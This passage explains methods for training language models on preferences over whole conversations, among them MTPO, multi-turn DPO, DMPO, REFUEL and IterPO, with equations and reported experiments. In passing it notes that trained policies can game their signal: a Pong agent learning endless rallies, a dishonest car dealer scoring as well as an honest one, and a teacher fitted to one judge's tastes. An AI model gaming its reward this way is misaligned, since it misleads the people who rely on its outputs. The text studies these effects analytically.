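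Wu and colleagues propose two algorithms. Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO) is an actor-critic method, meaning it learns scores for replies and uses them to adjust the policy. OMPO adds optimism, which here means using recent feedback to predict the next round's feedback.

OMPO provably comes within ε of an equilibrium after a number of policy updates proportional to 1/ε, so getting ten times closer takes about ten times as many updates. MTPO's bound on the divergence falls as 1/t, where t is the number of updates. This guarantees only that errors in win rates fall as 1/√t, so getting ten times closer could take a hundred times as many updates. The comparison is rough because the two results concern different games.

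### Can the penalty go?

The KL penalty helps MTPO converge, but it also changes the equilibrium. In the two-turn example, the equilibrium with the penalty gives A 35% of the time, B 13% and C 53%. Without the penalty, it gives A 14% of the time, B 29% and C 57%. A policy that always gives C wins 56% of comparisons against the penalised equilibrium. Lowering α reduces this bias but also weakens the pull that makes the updates converge.

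Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study an algorithm that does without the penalty. Simple self-play updates without a penalty tend to circle the equilibrium, because the policy always responds to an opponent that is about to change. Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Update (OMWU) corrects for this by looking one step ahead:

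1. Start from a saved policy and take a trial step, using the win rates from the previous round.
2. Measure how often each reply beats the trial policy.
3. Go back to the saved policy, take the step again with the new win rates, and save the result.

Chen and colleagues prove that after an initial period, the policy's divergence from an equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor with every update. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to store earlier ones.

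An earlier result by Wei and co-workers (2020) required a unique equilibrium and allowed for an extremely long initial period. In the example without a penalty, which has three replies and a smallest equilibrium share of 1/7, one factor in the old bound is 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion. The corresponding factor in the new bound is 7⁶, or about 118,000. Both bounds contain other factors, so neither number is a count of updates.

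The new result still assumes an equilibrium that gives every reply a positive probability. The table of A, B and C meets this condition. Adding a lesson D that loses to all three violates it, because any equilibrium would give D zero probability. Most texts a language model could write are like D, so the assumption is plausible only for a short list of good candidates.

Convergence speed also depends heavily on the table of preferences. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that a broad class of algorithms, including OMWU, can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two options per player. Chen and colleagues' own theorem covers single replies. In a conversation, one could treat each complete plan as a single option, but there would be far too many to update separately.

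Many trainers will want a penalty anyway, because it keeps the model's text close to text the judge can assess reliably. Convergence without a penalty matters most to a trainer who trusts the judge and wants a policy that no other policy beats.

### Finding the replies worth comparing

MTPO's theorem assumes exact scores for every reply. In practice, a trainer learns about a reply only after the model has produced it, so an algorithm that converges quickly in theory can still fail if the right replies never appear in the comparisons.

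Nan and colleagues prove that ordinary self-play can need a very large number of samples to approach the equilibrium. They study INPO, a method for single replies that samples from the current policy, collects preferences and fits the next policy directly to them. In their example, the policy can stay a fixed distance from the equilibrium until the number of samples is exponential in 1/α. With α = 0.01, INPO has at least a 50% chance of making no real progress through about nine billion samples. With α = 0.1, the same formula gives fewer than two samples, so the result is a concern only when the penalty is weak.

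A weak penalty lets the equilibrium rely on replies that the reference policy almost never gives. Self-play may never sample these replies, because its policies are still close to the reference.

Nan and colleagues' remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to look for gaps in the data. Each round has three parts:

1. ENPO samples pairs of replies, one from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates how often each reply collected so far beats the current policy.
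2. It fits the next policy to these win rates. An extra term keeps that policy close to the current one.
3. It picks a new explorer whose replies would best reveal where the new policy could still be wrong, given the data so far.

The theorem for ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/α. The total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. But the number of comparisons needed in each round grows as the cube of the round number, so the hundredth round alone takes about a million. Nan and colleagues say that better sampling could reduce this number.

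A second algorithm, BENPO, lowers the growth of the total shortfall from √T to log T and also avoids the exponential dependence. But it has to fit explicit models of the judge's preferences and solve the resulting game in every round, which is much harder with a language model.

Nan and colleagues tested a simplified version, called DENPO, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They tried four step sizes each for DENPO and INPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of single replies judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the best DENPO setting had an average win rate of 47.9% over three runs, and the best INPO setting had 45.8%. DENPO had its best result with the largest step size, while INPO fell to 26.8% at that size, below the starting model's 28.6%.

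DENPO was therefore much less sensitive to the step size, but its advantage over a well-tuned INPO was small. A reward model supplied the training feedback, so the experiment probably contained few preference cycles, if any, to resolve.

ENPO's and BENPO's guarantees are also for single replies, and exploration is harder in conversations. If an unbeaten lesson depends on several rare replies, the reference policy will almost never give all of them in one lesson. The explorer can't simply produce them either, because whether the later replies still make sense depends on the student's answers.

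## How are language models trained on pairs of conversations?

A language model has no table with an entry for every possible dialogue, so a trainer has to use sampled conversations to estimate quantities that MTPO's theorem assumes are known. One approach keeps the usual parts of reinforcement learning. The model holds conversations, a judge compares them, and a second network estimates which replies deserve credit for the result. The other approach drops the second network and trains the model directly on the judge's choices. This takes less compute, but when conversations last several turns, it can reinforce a poor reply because the rest of the conversation happened to go well.

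### The full pipeline

Shani and colleagues built a neural-network version of MTPO and trained it without human users or human judges. In their main task, a model playing a teacher learns to teach a model playing a student.

1. Write example lessons. Google's Gemini Ultra writes complete lessons, producing both sides at once so that they fit together. The prompt names a topic and some randomly chosen traits, such as a student who gets anxious unless she can ask questions.
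2. Train two smaller models to imitate these lessons, one as the teacher and one as the student. The teacher is the starting policy, and the student serves as the simulated user.
3. Train a judge. The two small models produce pairs of lessons, and a large model picks the better lesson in each pair according to written criteria. A small preference model then learns to predict these choices.
4. Sample. The teacher gives two lessons from the same prompt, and the preference model estimates the probability that one is better than the other.
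5. Update the teacher, so that replies leading to better results than expected become more likely. Then return to step 4 with new prompts.

The update in step 5 is an actor-critic method, in which the critic is a network that reads the dialogue so far and predicts the final result. If the critic gives the teacher a 50% chance of winning before a question and a 60% chance once the student has answered, the question earns a credit of about 0.10, less its KL cost. Some of that credit may be due to an unusually helpful student, but this averages out over many lessons. For a reply y with credit A, the policy's loss is

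−A · log π(y | x) + α · KL(π ‖ μ),

where the divergence is the one at dialogue x. The critic gives one value per turn, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' critic gave one per token. This matches the theory, in which a whole reply is a single action.

MTPO's update penalises the policy for moving away from its previous version and from the reference policy, but the neural version Shani and colleagues ran keeps only the second penalty. They argue that it provides enough stability, though they expect that restoring the first would help. Because the first penalty is missing, the convergence proof wouldn't cover their algorithm even if the neural networks introduced no errors.

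This pipeline needs five models: the policy, the critic, the reference policy, the preference model and the simulated student. On 16 of Google's TPU chips, one training step on a ten-turn lesson took about ten seconds, so 10,000 steps would take more than a day. The largest trained model had 3 billion parameters, which is small for a chatbot.

### Skipping the reward model for a single reply

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023, needs only the policy, the reference policy and a set of labelled pairs. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, set out its derivation before extending it. It starts from the best compromise between reward and the KL penalty,

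π\*(y | x) = μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x) / μ(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The best policy thus determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. That constant cancels when we subtract the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. We can put the difference into the Bradley–Terry model, with the policy in training, π, in place of π\*. If w is the reply the judge preferred and l is the other one, the loss is

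−log σ(β log[π(w | x) / μ(w | x)] − β log[π(l | x) / μ(l | x)]).

At the start of training, π equals μ, so the loss is 0.69. If β = 0.1 and an update doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to 0.63. With the same β, if judges prefer one reply to the other 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest once training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the other's by about 22,000. RLHF makes the same shift for a reward gap of 1, but it needs a separate reward model.

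### What the user's answers add

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what changes when the model gives several replies and someone else writes in between. Let V(x) be the best average result that a policy can achieve from dialogue x onwards, counting both the final utility and the KL penalties still to come. Let Q(x, y) be the average of V over the answers a user might give to reply y. (After the last reply, Q is simply the utility.) At each turn, the best policy satisfies

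β log[π\*(y | x) / μ(y | x)] = Q(x, y) − V(x).

This is the equation for a single reply again, with V(x) in place of β log Z(x). Adding it up over all the turns, and rearranging, splits the utility of a conversation into three parts:

u = β · Σ log[π\*(yₕ | xₕ) / μ(yₕ | xₕ)] + V(x₁) + Σ [V(xₕ₊₁) − Q(xₕ, yₕ)].

The first part depends on the model's replies, and the second is the value of the opening prompt. The third is luck, which measures how much better each of the user's answers left the conversation than the average answer would have.

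The chatbot can answer a vague request immediately, for a utility of 1, or ask a question. Half the users reply clearly, which leads to a utility of 3, and the other half reply unclearly, which leads to 0. If β = 1 and the reference policy asks half the time, the best policy asks 62% of the time.

| Conversation | Utility | Replies | Starting value | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, clear reply | 3 | 0.22 | 1.28 | 1.50 |
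| Ask, unclear reply | 0 | 0.22 | 1.28 | −1.50 |
| Answer at once | 1 | −0.28 | 1.28 | 0 |

When we compare two conversations from the same prompt, the starting value cancels but the effect of luck remains. For example, the first two conversations contain the same question, and one is much better than the other only because of the user's answer.

The simplest extension of DPO leaves luck out of the loss. The resulting errors would average out if the probability of a verdict depended linearly on utility, but it follows a logistic curve. In this example the harm is mild, since the fitted policy asks 57% of the time. The harm is severe in the earlier example of a tutor who can open with revision or with hard problems. There, the hard opening wins 58.5% of comparisons but lowers average utility by 1.2. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that uses each opening half the time, the best policy for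 average utility almost never opens with hard problems, but the fitted policy does so 97% of the time, even with unlimited data.

### Multi-turn DPO

Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a task without luck. Their model solves mathematics problems by writing Python code, reading the output and continuing for up to six rounds. The same code gives the same output, so the luck term is zero and the loss is exact:

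−log σ(β · Σ log[π/μ] over the winner's replies − β · Σ log[π/μ] over the loser's replies).

The printed formula swaps the winner and loser, so training with it would make the losing conversation more likely. *SDPO* gives the same loss for an earlier method called ETO, and notes that ETO applies this loss to whole sessions without a rigorous proof.

The sums cover only the text the model wrote. The trainer masks the interpreter's output by leaving those tokens out of the loss. Without the mask, training would also change how well the model predicts error messages, which isn't part of its job.

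For each problem, Xiong and colleagues sampled 30 solutions, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous version for variety. They discarded solutions in which the code had failed but the model gave a memorised answer, then paired a solution that reached the right answer with one that didn't. Each round produced 15,000–20,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy on two sets of problems for Gemma 1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model.

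| Training | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Repeated DPO without the mask | 81.7% | 48.9% |
| Multi-turn DPO, one round | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Multi-turn DPO, three rounds | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Multi-turn DPO with a fixed reference policy | 79.9% | 48.0% |

Masking raised scores by about two points on each test. New data also helped, though each round also replaced the reference policy with the latest model. Updating the reference lets the model move further from its starting point over several rounds, and it worked much better than keeping the original reference. Xiong and colleagues note that a strong penalty for moving away from the original model helps preserve its abilities on other tasks, which these tests don't measure.

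They say the loss is biased when a person or another model writes the answers. To correct this, they suggest training a value network, estimating the luck in each conversation and subtracting it inside the loss. Training a second network would remove much of the method's advantage over actor-critic training, and they left this correction for later work.

### DMPO

Shi and colleagues take another route, aimed at agents (models that act in an environment, such as a shopping website). Ordinary DPO penalises changes in the policy at each dialogue, which gives every dialogue its own constant Z(x). Their method, DMPO, instead penalises changes in the occupancy measure d(x, y), the share of turns on which a policy has reached dialogue x and gives reply y, with earlier turns counting more. These shares add up to one over all dialogues together, so there is only one constant:

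r(x, y) = β log[d\*(x, y) / d_μ(x, y)] + β log Z.

A conversation's total reward then contains one copy of log Z per turn, weighted by the discount factor γ. These copies cancel between conversations of the same length. To make them cancel between conversations of different lengths, Shi and colleagues divide each total by the sum of its discount weights. The user's probabilities cancel in the ratio of occupancy measures, leaving a weighted version of the multi-turn DPO loss:

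−log σ(β · Σ φ(t, T) log[π/μ] for the winner − β · Σ φ(t, T) log[π/μ] for the loser),

where T is that conversation's own number of turns, t counts them from zero, and φ(t, T) = γᵗ(1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γᵀ). For five turns and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16.

Dividing by length assumes instead that the judge compares average reward per turn, so ten turns that earn 1 point each are no better than five such turns. *SDPO* (2025), which trains agents for social situations, disputes how DMPO applies the Bradley–Terry model and points out that Shi and colleagues don't justify dividing by length.

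DMPO doesn't remove the effect of luck either. If two dialogues differ only in what the user answered, the formula for d\* makes the luckier one more common, which no policy can do. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal occupancy measure may be unattainable, and describe the loss as a good approximation. The opening reply has a weight of 1 whatever γ is, so DMPO would make the same mistake as multi-turn DPO in the example of the hard opening.

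The reported gains over ordinary DPO are small. Shi and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks, always treating an expert's trajectory as the winner and the model's own as the loser. When the losing trajectories included repetition and nonsense, DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower in the other two. With those trajectories removed, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar science tasks, against 0.685 for ETO, but the two methods scored nearly the same on unfamiliar science tasks and on shopping. DMPO's advantage was clearest when the losing trajectories were long, which made ordinary DPO much worse but barely affected DMPO. This is consistent with the low weight DMPO gives to late turns, where a failing agent tends to repeat itself. But a real conversation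 may go wrong at the end, and the same weighting would then give the mistake little influence on training.

### REFUEL

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, average the luck out instead of assuming it away. Their method, REFUEL, works in rounds:

1. The current policy πₜ holds a complete conversation with a simulated user.
2. The trainer picks a turn at random, goes back to it, and has πₜ give another reply y′ in place of y and continue to the end.
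3. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
4. The trainer fits the next policy by minimising the squared difference between

(1/η) · (log[π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)] − log[π(y′ | x) / πₜ(y′ | x)])

and the difference between the two scores. The step size η sets how far the policy moves.

Fitting with squared error gives the average of the targets. The score difference in one pair may reflect luck with the user, but over many pairs the differences average out to the true difference between the replies. For the hard opening, the average is −1.2, and one update with η = 1 would cut its share from 50% to 23%.

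If the targets were only verdicts, the hard opening would again look better. REFUEL therefore needs a reward model, which a trainer could fit to comparisons of whole conversations. Gao and colleagues used existing reward models.

At least one policy from the training rounds provably performs nearly as well as any rival policy, if the fit is accurate on average and the training conversations cover what the rival does. This doesn't guarantee the best possible policy, because the method includes no deliberate search for unusual replies.

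### Training on conversations the model no longer has

Multi-turn DPO and DMPO can both train on stored pairs of conversations, but these go out of date as the model changes. For example, if the old tutor lectured and the new one asks questions, the stored lessons contain few student answers, so the new tutor gets little practice responding to them. Small changes to each reply also compound over a conversation, so continued training on stored conversations may correct mistakes the model no longer makes. Gao and colleagues call this problem covariate shift.

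To separate this effect from others, Llama 3 8B was trained with the same regression loss on five kinds of data. Llama 3.1 70B simulated the user, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on 500 test dialogues.

| Training data | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored dialogues and replies, last turn only | 51.6% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
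| Stored dialogues, new replies, last turn only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Stored dialogues, new replies and continuations at any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| New dialogues and replies, last turn only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| New dialogues, replies and continuations at any turn (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

At the first turn, the dialogue contains none of the model's own replies, so there is no shift, and training on stored dialogues works at least as well as training on the model's own. By the fifth turn, models trained on their own dialogues had higher win rates. Each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the pattern is more reliable than any single gap. The same caution applies to the claim that REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama 3.1 70B in long dialogues. At the fifth turn, REFUEL's model beat the starting model 58.6% of the time, and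 the larger model beat it 55.4% of the time. At the first turn, the larger model was far ahead, with 70.4%.

The effect was larger in one test that replaced the simulated user with human questions from a stored dialogue, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. On the UltraInteract dataset, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the starting model, while the version that started from stored dialogues won 34.4%. On Anthropic's dialogues the figures were 82.8% and 78.6%, so the harm from using stored dialogues varied widely between datasets.

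Training on new conversations requires generating many messages. For a five-turn dialogue, REFUEL needs on average eight replies from the model and six messages from the simulated user to learn about one pair of replies. Starting from a stored dialogue and training only the last turn takes two replies and no simulated user. Going back to an earlier turn is easy only in a simulation. Gao and colleagues call it trivial for text generation, because a model can read the partial dialogue again. A real student can't forget the first answer before she hears the second.

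A trainer can compromise by collecting data in rounds, with a large batch in each. Xiong and colleagues used three rounds, and Gao and colleagues used two. Within a round, the data still become outdated as the policy changes.

### Batches from real users

Companies already have a source of conversations that needs no simulator. They put a model into service, log what happens for days or weeks, retrain it and release the new version. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, most of them at Meta, describe this as the common pattern in production and call it batch-online training. Their method, IterPO, turns each round into two jobs that ordinary single-reply tools can do:

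1. Fit a network Q(x, y) to the logged conversations, so that it predicts the final outcome from the dialogue so far and the next reply.
2. Train the model with GRPO on single replies, using Q as the reward.

Training doesn't require continuing the conversation, because Q already includes a prediction of how it would go. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q as the old policy's in every dialogue, the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. The proof assumes that Q is exact, but in practice Q is reliable only for replies that resemble those in the log. If a model always answers in the same style, its conversations provide little data about other styles, so they suggest deliberately varying its tone and length. Fitting Q by squared error also averages out chance variation in outcomes, as in REFUEL.

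Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO in six negotiation games, with one language model as the negotiator and another standing in for the public. They logged 400 conversations in each of four rounds. IterPO had the best score on new scenarios in five games. In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, IterPO raised the score from 0.52 to 0.70, while training each turn separately raised it to 0.58. In a price negotiation, IterPO scored 0.55 and training each turn separately scored 0.54, so looking ahead mattered much less. In the sixth game, about sharing camping supplies, IterPO scored 0.45, below the 0.54 scored by a method that learned only from whether the negotiation ended in agreement.

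IterPO learns from outcomes such as a sale price, not from comparisons. Jiang and colleagues say that collecting pairwise preferences over long conversations is often impractical. In principle, a trainer could label each logged conversation with its win rate against others from the same prompt, then fit Q to those win rates. This would approximate the scores that MTPO uses, apart from the KL penalties. But real users rarely start with identical prompts, and the experiments didn't include this method.

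### Rewards for every step

Agents that use tools may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether they succeeded, and much recent work tries to give them a reward at each step. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual options: running several continuations from each step, asking another language model to judge every step, measuring how likely the agent considers the correct answer after each step, or training a separate reward model. Each adds computation or requires information that a trainer may not have.

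Their alternative, PAIR, trains a small classifier to predict from the agent's internal activity whether the current step is correct. A simple classifier of this kind fails after an early mistake because it detects whether a step is consistent with earlier ones, so it scores a step that continues the error higher than one that repairs it. Using that score as a reward would train the agent not to correct itself. Patterns of attention (which earlier words the model draws on) were more reliable after mistakes, so PAIR uses them to correct the classifier. On ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, PAIR ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple classifier without this correction.

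PAIR learns from steps that someone has labelled correct or incorrect. Such labelling is feasible when a step is a database query, but whether a tutor's question is right may depend on how the rest of the lesson goes.

### Who trains this way?

Researchers still train agents on pairs of complete trajectories. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work at the command line, pairing a higher-scoring attempt with a lower-scoring one in the same environment. Automatically written checks score the attempts, which removes the main expense of having people read two long transcripts.

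This kind of training appears to be less widely used for conversation. Li and colleagues observed in late 2025 that the usual preference datasets still rarely contrasted whole dialogues. To make their own pairs, they took the opening turns of dialogues from an existing dataset and had a language model write up to five more turns for each conversation in the pair.

In all the training experiments described here, the labels came from a language model, a reward model, an automatic check or the assumption that an expert's attempt was better. None involved training a chatbot in public use on people's choices between whole conversations. Jiang and colleagues come closest to describing a company's practice, and the signal they propose to collect is whether the customer bought something.

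## Does the weaker signal match a reward in experiments?

In several experiments, training on comparisons has come close to training on a reward, and has sometimes matched it. Researchers usually take a task with a known reward, hide the reward from the learner, use it to decide which of two trajectories wins, and then measure how much reward the learner earns. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) calls this standard practice, and samples each preference from the Bradley–Terry model using the hidden total rewards of two whole trajectories. This method measures how much a learner loses by seeing only choices, but not whether a person would have made the same choices.

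### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2017. A program replaced the human judge, comparing short clips and always choosing the one with more reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, learning from 700 of these labels nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 labels, the learner did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success.

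The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 labels, the learner matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it reached nearly the same level, but more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved substantially but never matched reinforcement learning.

People's labels were usually a little less useful than the program's. On the robotics tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where human labels worked better because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. On Qbert, the learner trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run.

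In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on verdicts comparing two clips. On the robotics tasks, verdicts worked much better even though they contain less information, probably because rewards varied so much in scale that the exact totals were hard to fit. On the Atari games, where the team had clipped the rewards and the model mostly had to predict their sign, neither signal was consistently better.

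These results only partly carry over to whole conversations. The contractors were told to judge what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent got there, whereas someone comparing two complete lessons has to consider how each one developed. The timing of the labels also mattered. When they all came from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

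In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained an agent on comparisons and expert demonstrations, without using the games' scores. On seven of nine games, it beat an agent trained only by imitation, and on two it played better than humans. Because their agent learned from both signals, the result doesn't show how well comparisons would work alone.

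### Selling cars

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* notes that two of the main theoretical papers on judgments given at the end of a trajectory, by Wang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, didn't test the idea on language models. Shani and colleagues tested it on language models in two experiments.

One experiment uses Car Dealer, a task from *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of tests for models that act over several turns. A dealer tries to sell a car for as much as possible to a customer with a budget and particular tastes. In one sample dialogue, a buyer with a $70,000 budget turns down a Lexus at $72,000 and buys one at $69,500. Shani and colleagues trained two copies of T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to play the dealer and the customer. Another model extracted the sale price from each finished conversation, and that price served as the reward.

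They trained the dealer in four ways. Two used feedback on each new conversation, either the price itself or a comparison computed from two prices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The other two fitted a model to a stored set of such comparisons, using a reward model for multi-turn RLHF and a preference model for MTPO. The table gives the average price over five training runs, presumably in thousands of dollars, with 95% confidence intervals.

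| Training signal | Algorithm | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| The price | Standard reinforcement learning | 58.4 ± 0.3 |
| Comparisons computed during training | MTPO | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
| Reward model fitted to stored comparisons | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 ± 0.3 |
| Preference model fitted to stored comparisons | MTPO | 58.6 ± 0.3 |

Shani and colleagues conclude that MTPO learns as well as reinforcement learning with the price as the reward. That conclusion is fair when the comparisons come from the preference model. But the dealer trained on comparisons computed directly from prices earned about 2% less than the one trained on the price itself, and the intervals don't overlap.

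The preference model did better than the formula it was imitating, which is odd because it couldn't have had more information about the prices. Its predictions may have been smoother and easier to learn from, or the settings may have suited it better. Either way, 58.6 is weak evidence that comparisons can work better than the price as a training signal.

The shortfall with computed comparisons could arise because winning more often doesn't always mean earning more. A dealer who holds out for a high price can win most comparisons but earn less on average because some customers walk away. An average price doesn't show how many customers were lost.

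Car Dealer tests the algorithm but provides little evidence about human judgement, because every verdict came from the price. Each conversation has a utility by construction, and the link function is exactly logistic. Neither fatigue nor the dealer's behaviour affects the simulated verdicts. If one dealer lied about the car and another was honest, and both sold at the same price, each would win half the time. A human reader would probably prefer the honest dealer.

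### Teaching a simulated student

The other experiment, Education Dialogue, uses the simulated lessons described earlier, with training labels from Google's Gemini Ultra. It has no price or other score to recover. The topics range from photosynthesis to the Cold War. Each student prefers lectures, discussion, hands-on activities, or stories and games, and the teacher has to discover which during the lesson. Some students become rude or anxious when they don't get what they like.

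Gemini was instructed to look for clear and enthusiastic explanations, for a student who feels comfortable asking questions and challenging ideas, and for things other than whether the student understood the topic. The instructions didn't mention accuracy, and in one published sample the teacher lists "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers of the First World War. A high win rate in this experiment therefore means that Gemini preferred how the lesson went, not that the student learned more.

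To find out whether verdicts on whole lessons helped, Shani and colleagues also trained teachers on comparisons of single replies, which they labelled in two ways:

- **Predicted:** the judge read the lesson so far and two possible replies, and chose the reply that it expected to lead to a better lesson.
- **Continued:** the trainer continued the lesson to the end from each reply, and the judge compared the two finished lessons.

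They used each set of labels to train one teacher with RLHF and one with Nash-MD, the single-reply algorithm that MTPO builds on. The table shows how often the teachers trained on whole lessons beat the others, as judged by Flan-T5 XL, a smaller language model. They trained three runs of each method, and each figure averages the nine pairings between two methods' runs.

| Opponent | Multi-turn RLHF | MTPO | MTPO-τ |
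|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.8% | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| RLHF, predicted labels | 60.1% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| RLHF, continued labels | 59.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Nash-MD, predicted labels | 67.2% | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| Nash-MD, continued labels | 55.0% | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | – | 56.7% | 58.8% |

All three whole-lesson methods won most of their comparisons against every turn-level method. The result is more certain for MTPO-τ than for multi-turn RLHF, whose win rates varied much more between runs. Multi-turn RLHF's win rate of 60.1% had a standard deviation of 6 points, while MTPO-τ's win rate of 64.6% had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

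Shani and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of turn-level training. The effect of one reply on a whole lesson is hard to judge, labels go out of date as the teacher changes, and turn-level comparisons never include lessons that took another path. Their results cast some doubt on whether the first is the main explanation. The judge didn't have to predict anything to produce the continued labels, yet the RLHF teacher trained on them won only 48.5% of comparisons with the one trained on predicted labels. Chance may have cancelled out some of the benefit of the continued labels, because a good reply can lead to a poor lesson if the student responds badly.

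The experiment also changes the algorithm along with the verdicts. The turn-level methods treat each reply as a separate problem, while the others optimise the complete lesson. It is therefore hard to say how much each change contributed to the gain.

### When the Nash method did worse

With turn-level labels, aiming for a Nash equilibrium worked less well than maximising a reward. RLHF beat Nash-MD in 62.8% of comparisons when both used predicted labels, and in 56.8% when both used continued labels. Shani and colleagues suspect that the labels produced inaccurate models of the judge's preferences. Nash-MD would then have found the equilibrium of an inaccurate model, while RLHF stayed closer to the starting policy and did less damage.

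They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the theory. An equilibrium is unbeaten only under the preferences used to compute it, so errors in those preferences can make it easy to beat under the real ones. A trainer with poor labels may do better with a method that changes the model less.

### A larger lead with Gemini as judge

Shani and colleagues then repeated the main comparisons on two model sizes, with Gemini Ultra as the judge and 1,000 conversations for each entry.

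| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ against the starting model | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| MTPO-τ against RLHF with predicted labels | 72.3% | 93% or 95% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against RLHF with predicted labels | 54.8% | 82.0% |

(The paper prints two figures for one of the comparisons at the larger size, which add up to 102%, so the true value could be either of those shown.)

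MTPO-τ's win rate against multi-turn RLHF is much higher here (71.2%) than with Flan-T5 (58.8%). Flan-T5 may be a less reliable judge. If it picked the wrong lesson at random in 29% of pairs, a true win rate of 71.2% would appear as about 58.8%. Alternatively, because Gemini supplied the training labels, the teacher may have learned some preferences of Gemini's that other judges don't share. The two explanations have very different implications for real students, but these results can't distinguish between them.

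The gap between the methods also widened with model size, but not entirely because MTPO-τ improved. RLHF with predicted labels, the turn-level baseline, beat its starting model 79.4% of the time at 770 million parameters but only 70.5% at 3 billion, so MTPO-τ was compared with a weaker baseline at the larger size.

No human judges or real students took part in these lessons. Shani and colleagues argue that human ratings would be irrelevant because the goal was to match Gemini's preferences, which is reasonable for testing an algorithm. They describe the work as a proof of concept and name the small models and simulated environments as limitations. The results are good evidence that judgments of whole conversations can train a policy to produce conversations that the same judge prefers, but weak evidence that people would prefer the trained teacher.

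### Does MTPO's lead show that preferences are cyclic?

MTPO's lead over RLHF in Education Dialogue doesn't show that Gemini's preferences contained cycles. Shani and colleagues say they expected the lead because Education Dialogue has no underlying reward, and MTPO, unlike RLHF, doesn't need a utility to exist. However, MTPO also beat RLHF in Car Dealer, by 5.4 in average price, when both learned from stored comparisons. Cycles were impossible there because a Bradley–Terry model produced every verdict.

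The win rates in Education Dialogue don't form a cycle either. With Flan-T5 as the judge, the eight policies, including the starting model, fit a single ranking in which each one beats all those below it. Averaging could still hide cycles between individual lessons, but the published win rates can be explained without them.

The lead has other possible explanations. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a Bradley–Terry reward, perhaps because it depends less on the policy that produced the data. A true Bradley–Terry judge removes that advantage when data are unlimited, so in Car Dealer it must come from limited data or imperfect fitting. In Education Dialogue, the test also counted wins, which MTPO maximises directly and RLHF doesn't. Shani and colleagues also tuned the preference-based methods more. They tried six strengths of KL penalty for all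 the multi-turn methods, but for the preference-based ones they also tried four settings of the mixture with the reference policy.

### Rankings against a judge's scores

More recent experiments often compare verdicts with a judge's numerical scores, because many tasks have no true reward. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to plan trips and write research reports. It found that as an agent improves, a language model's scores for its attempts bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. Scoring the same attempt again can change its score by about as much as the scores of different attempts differ. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so it magnifies this noise.

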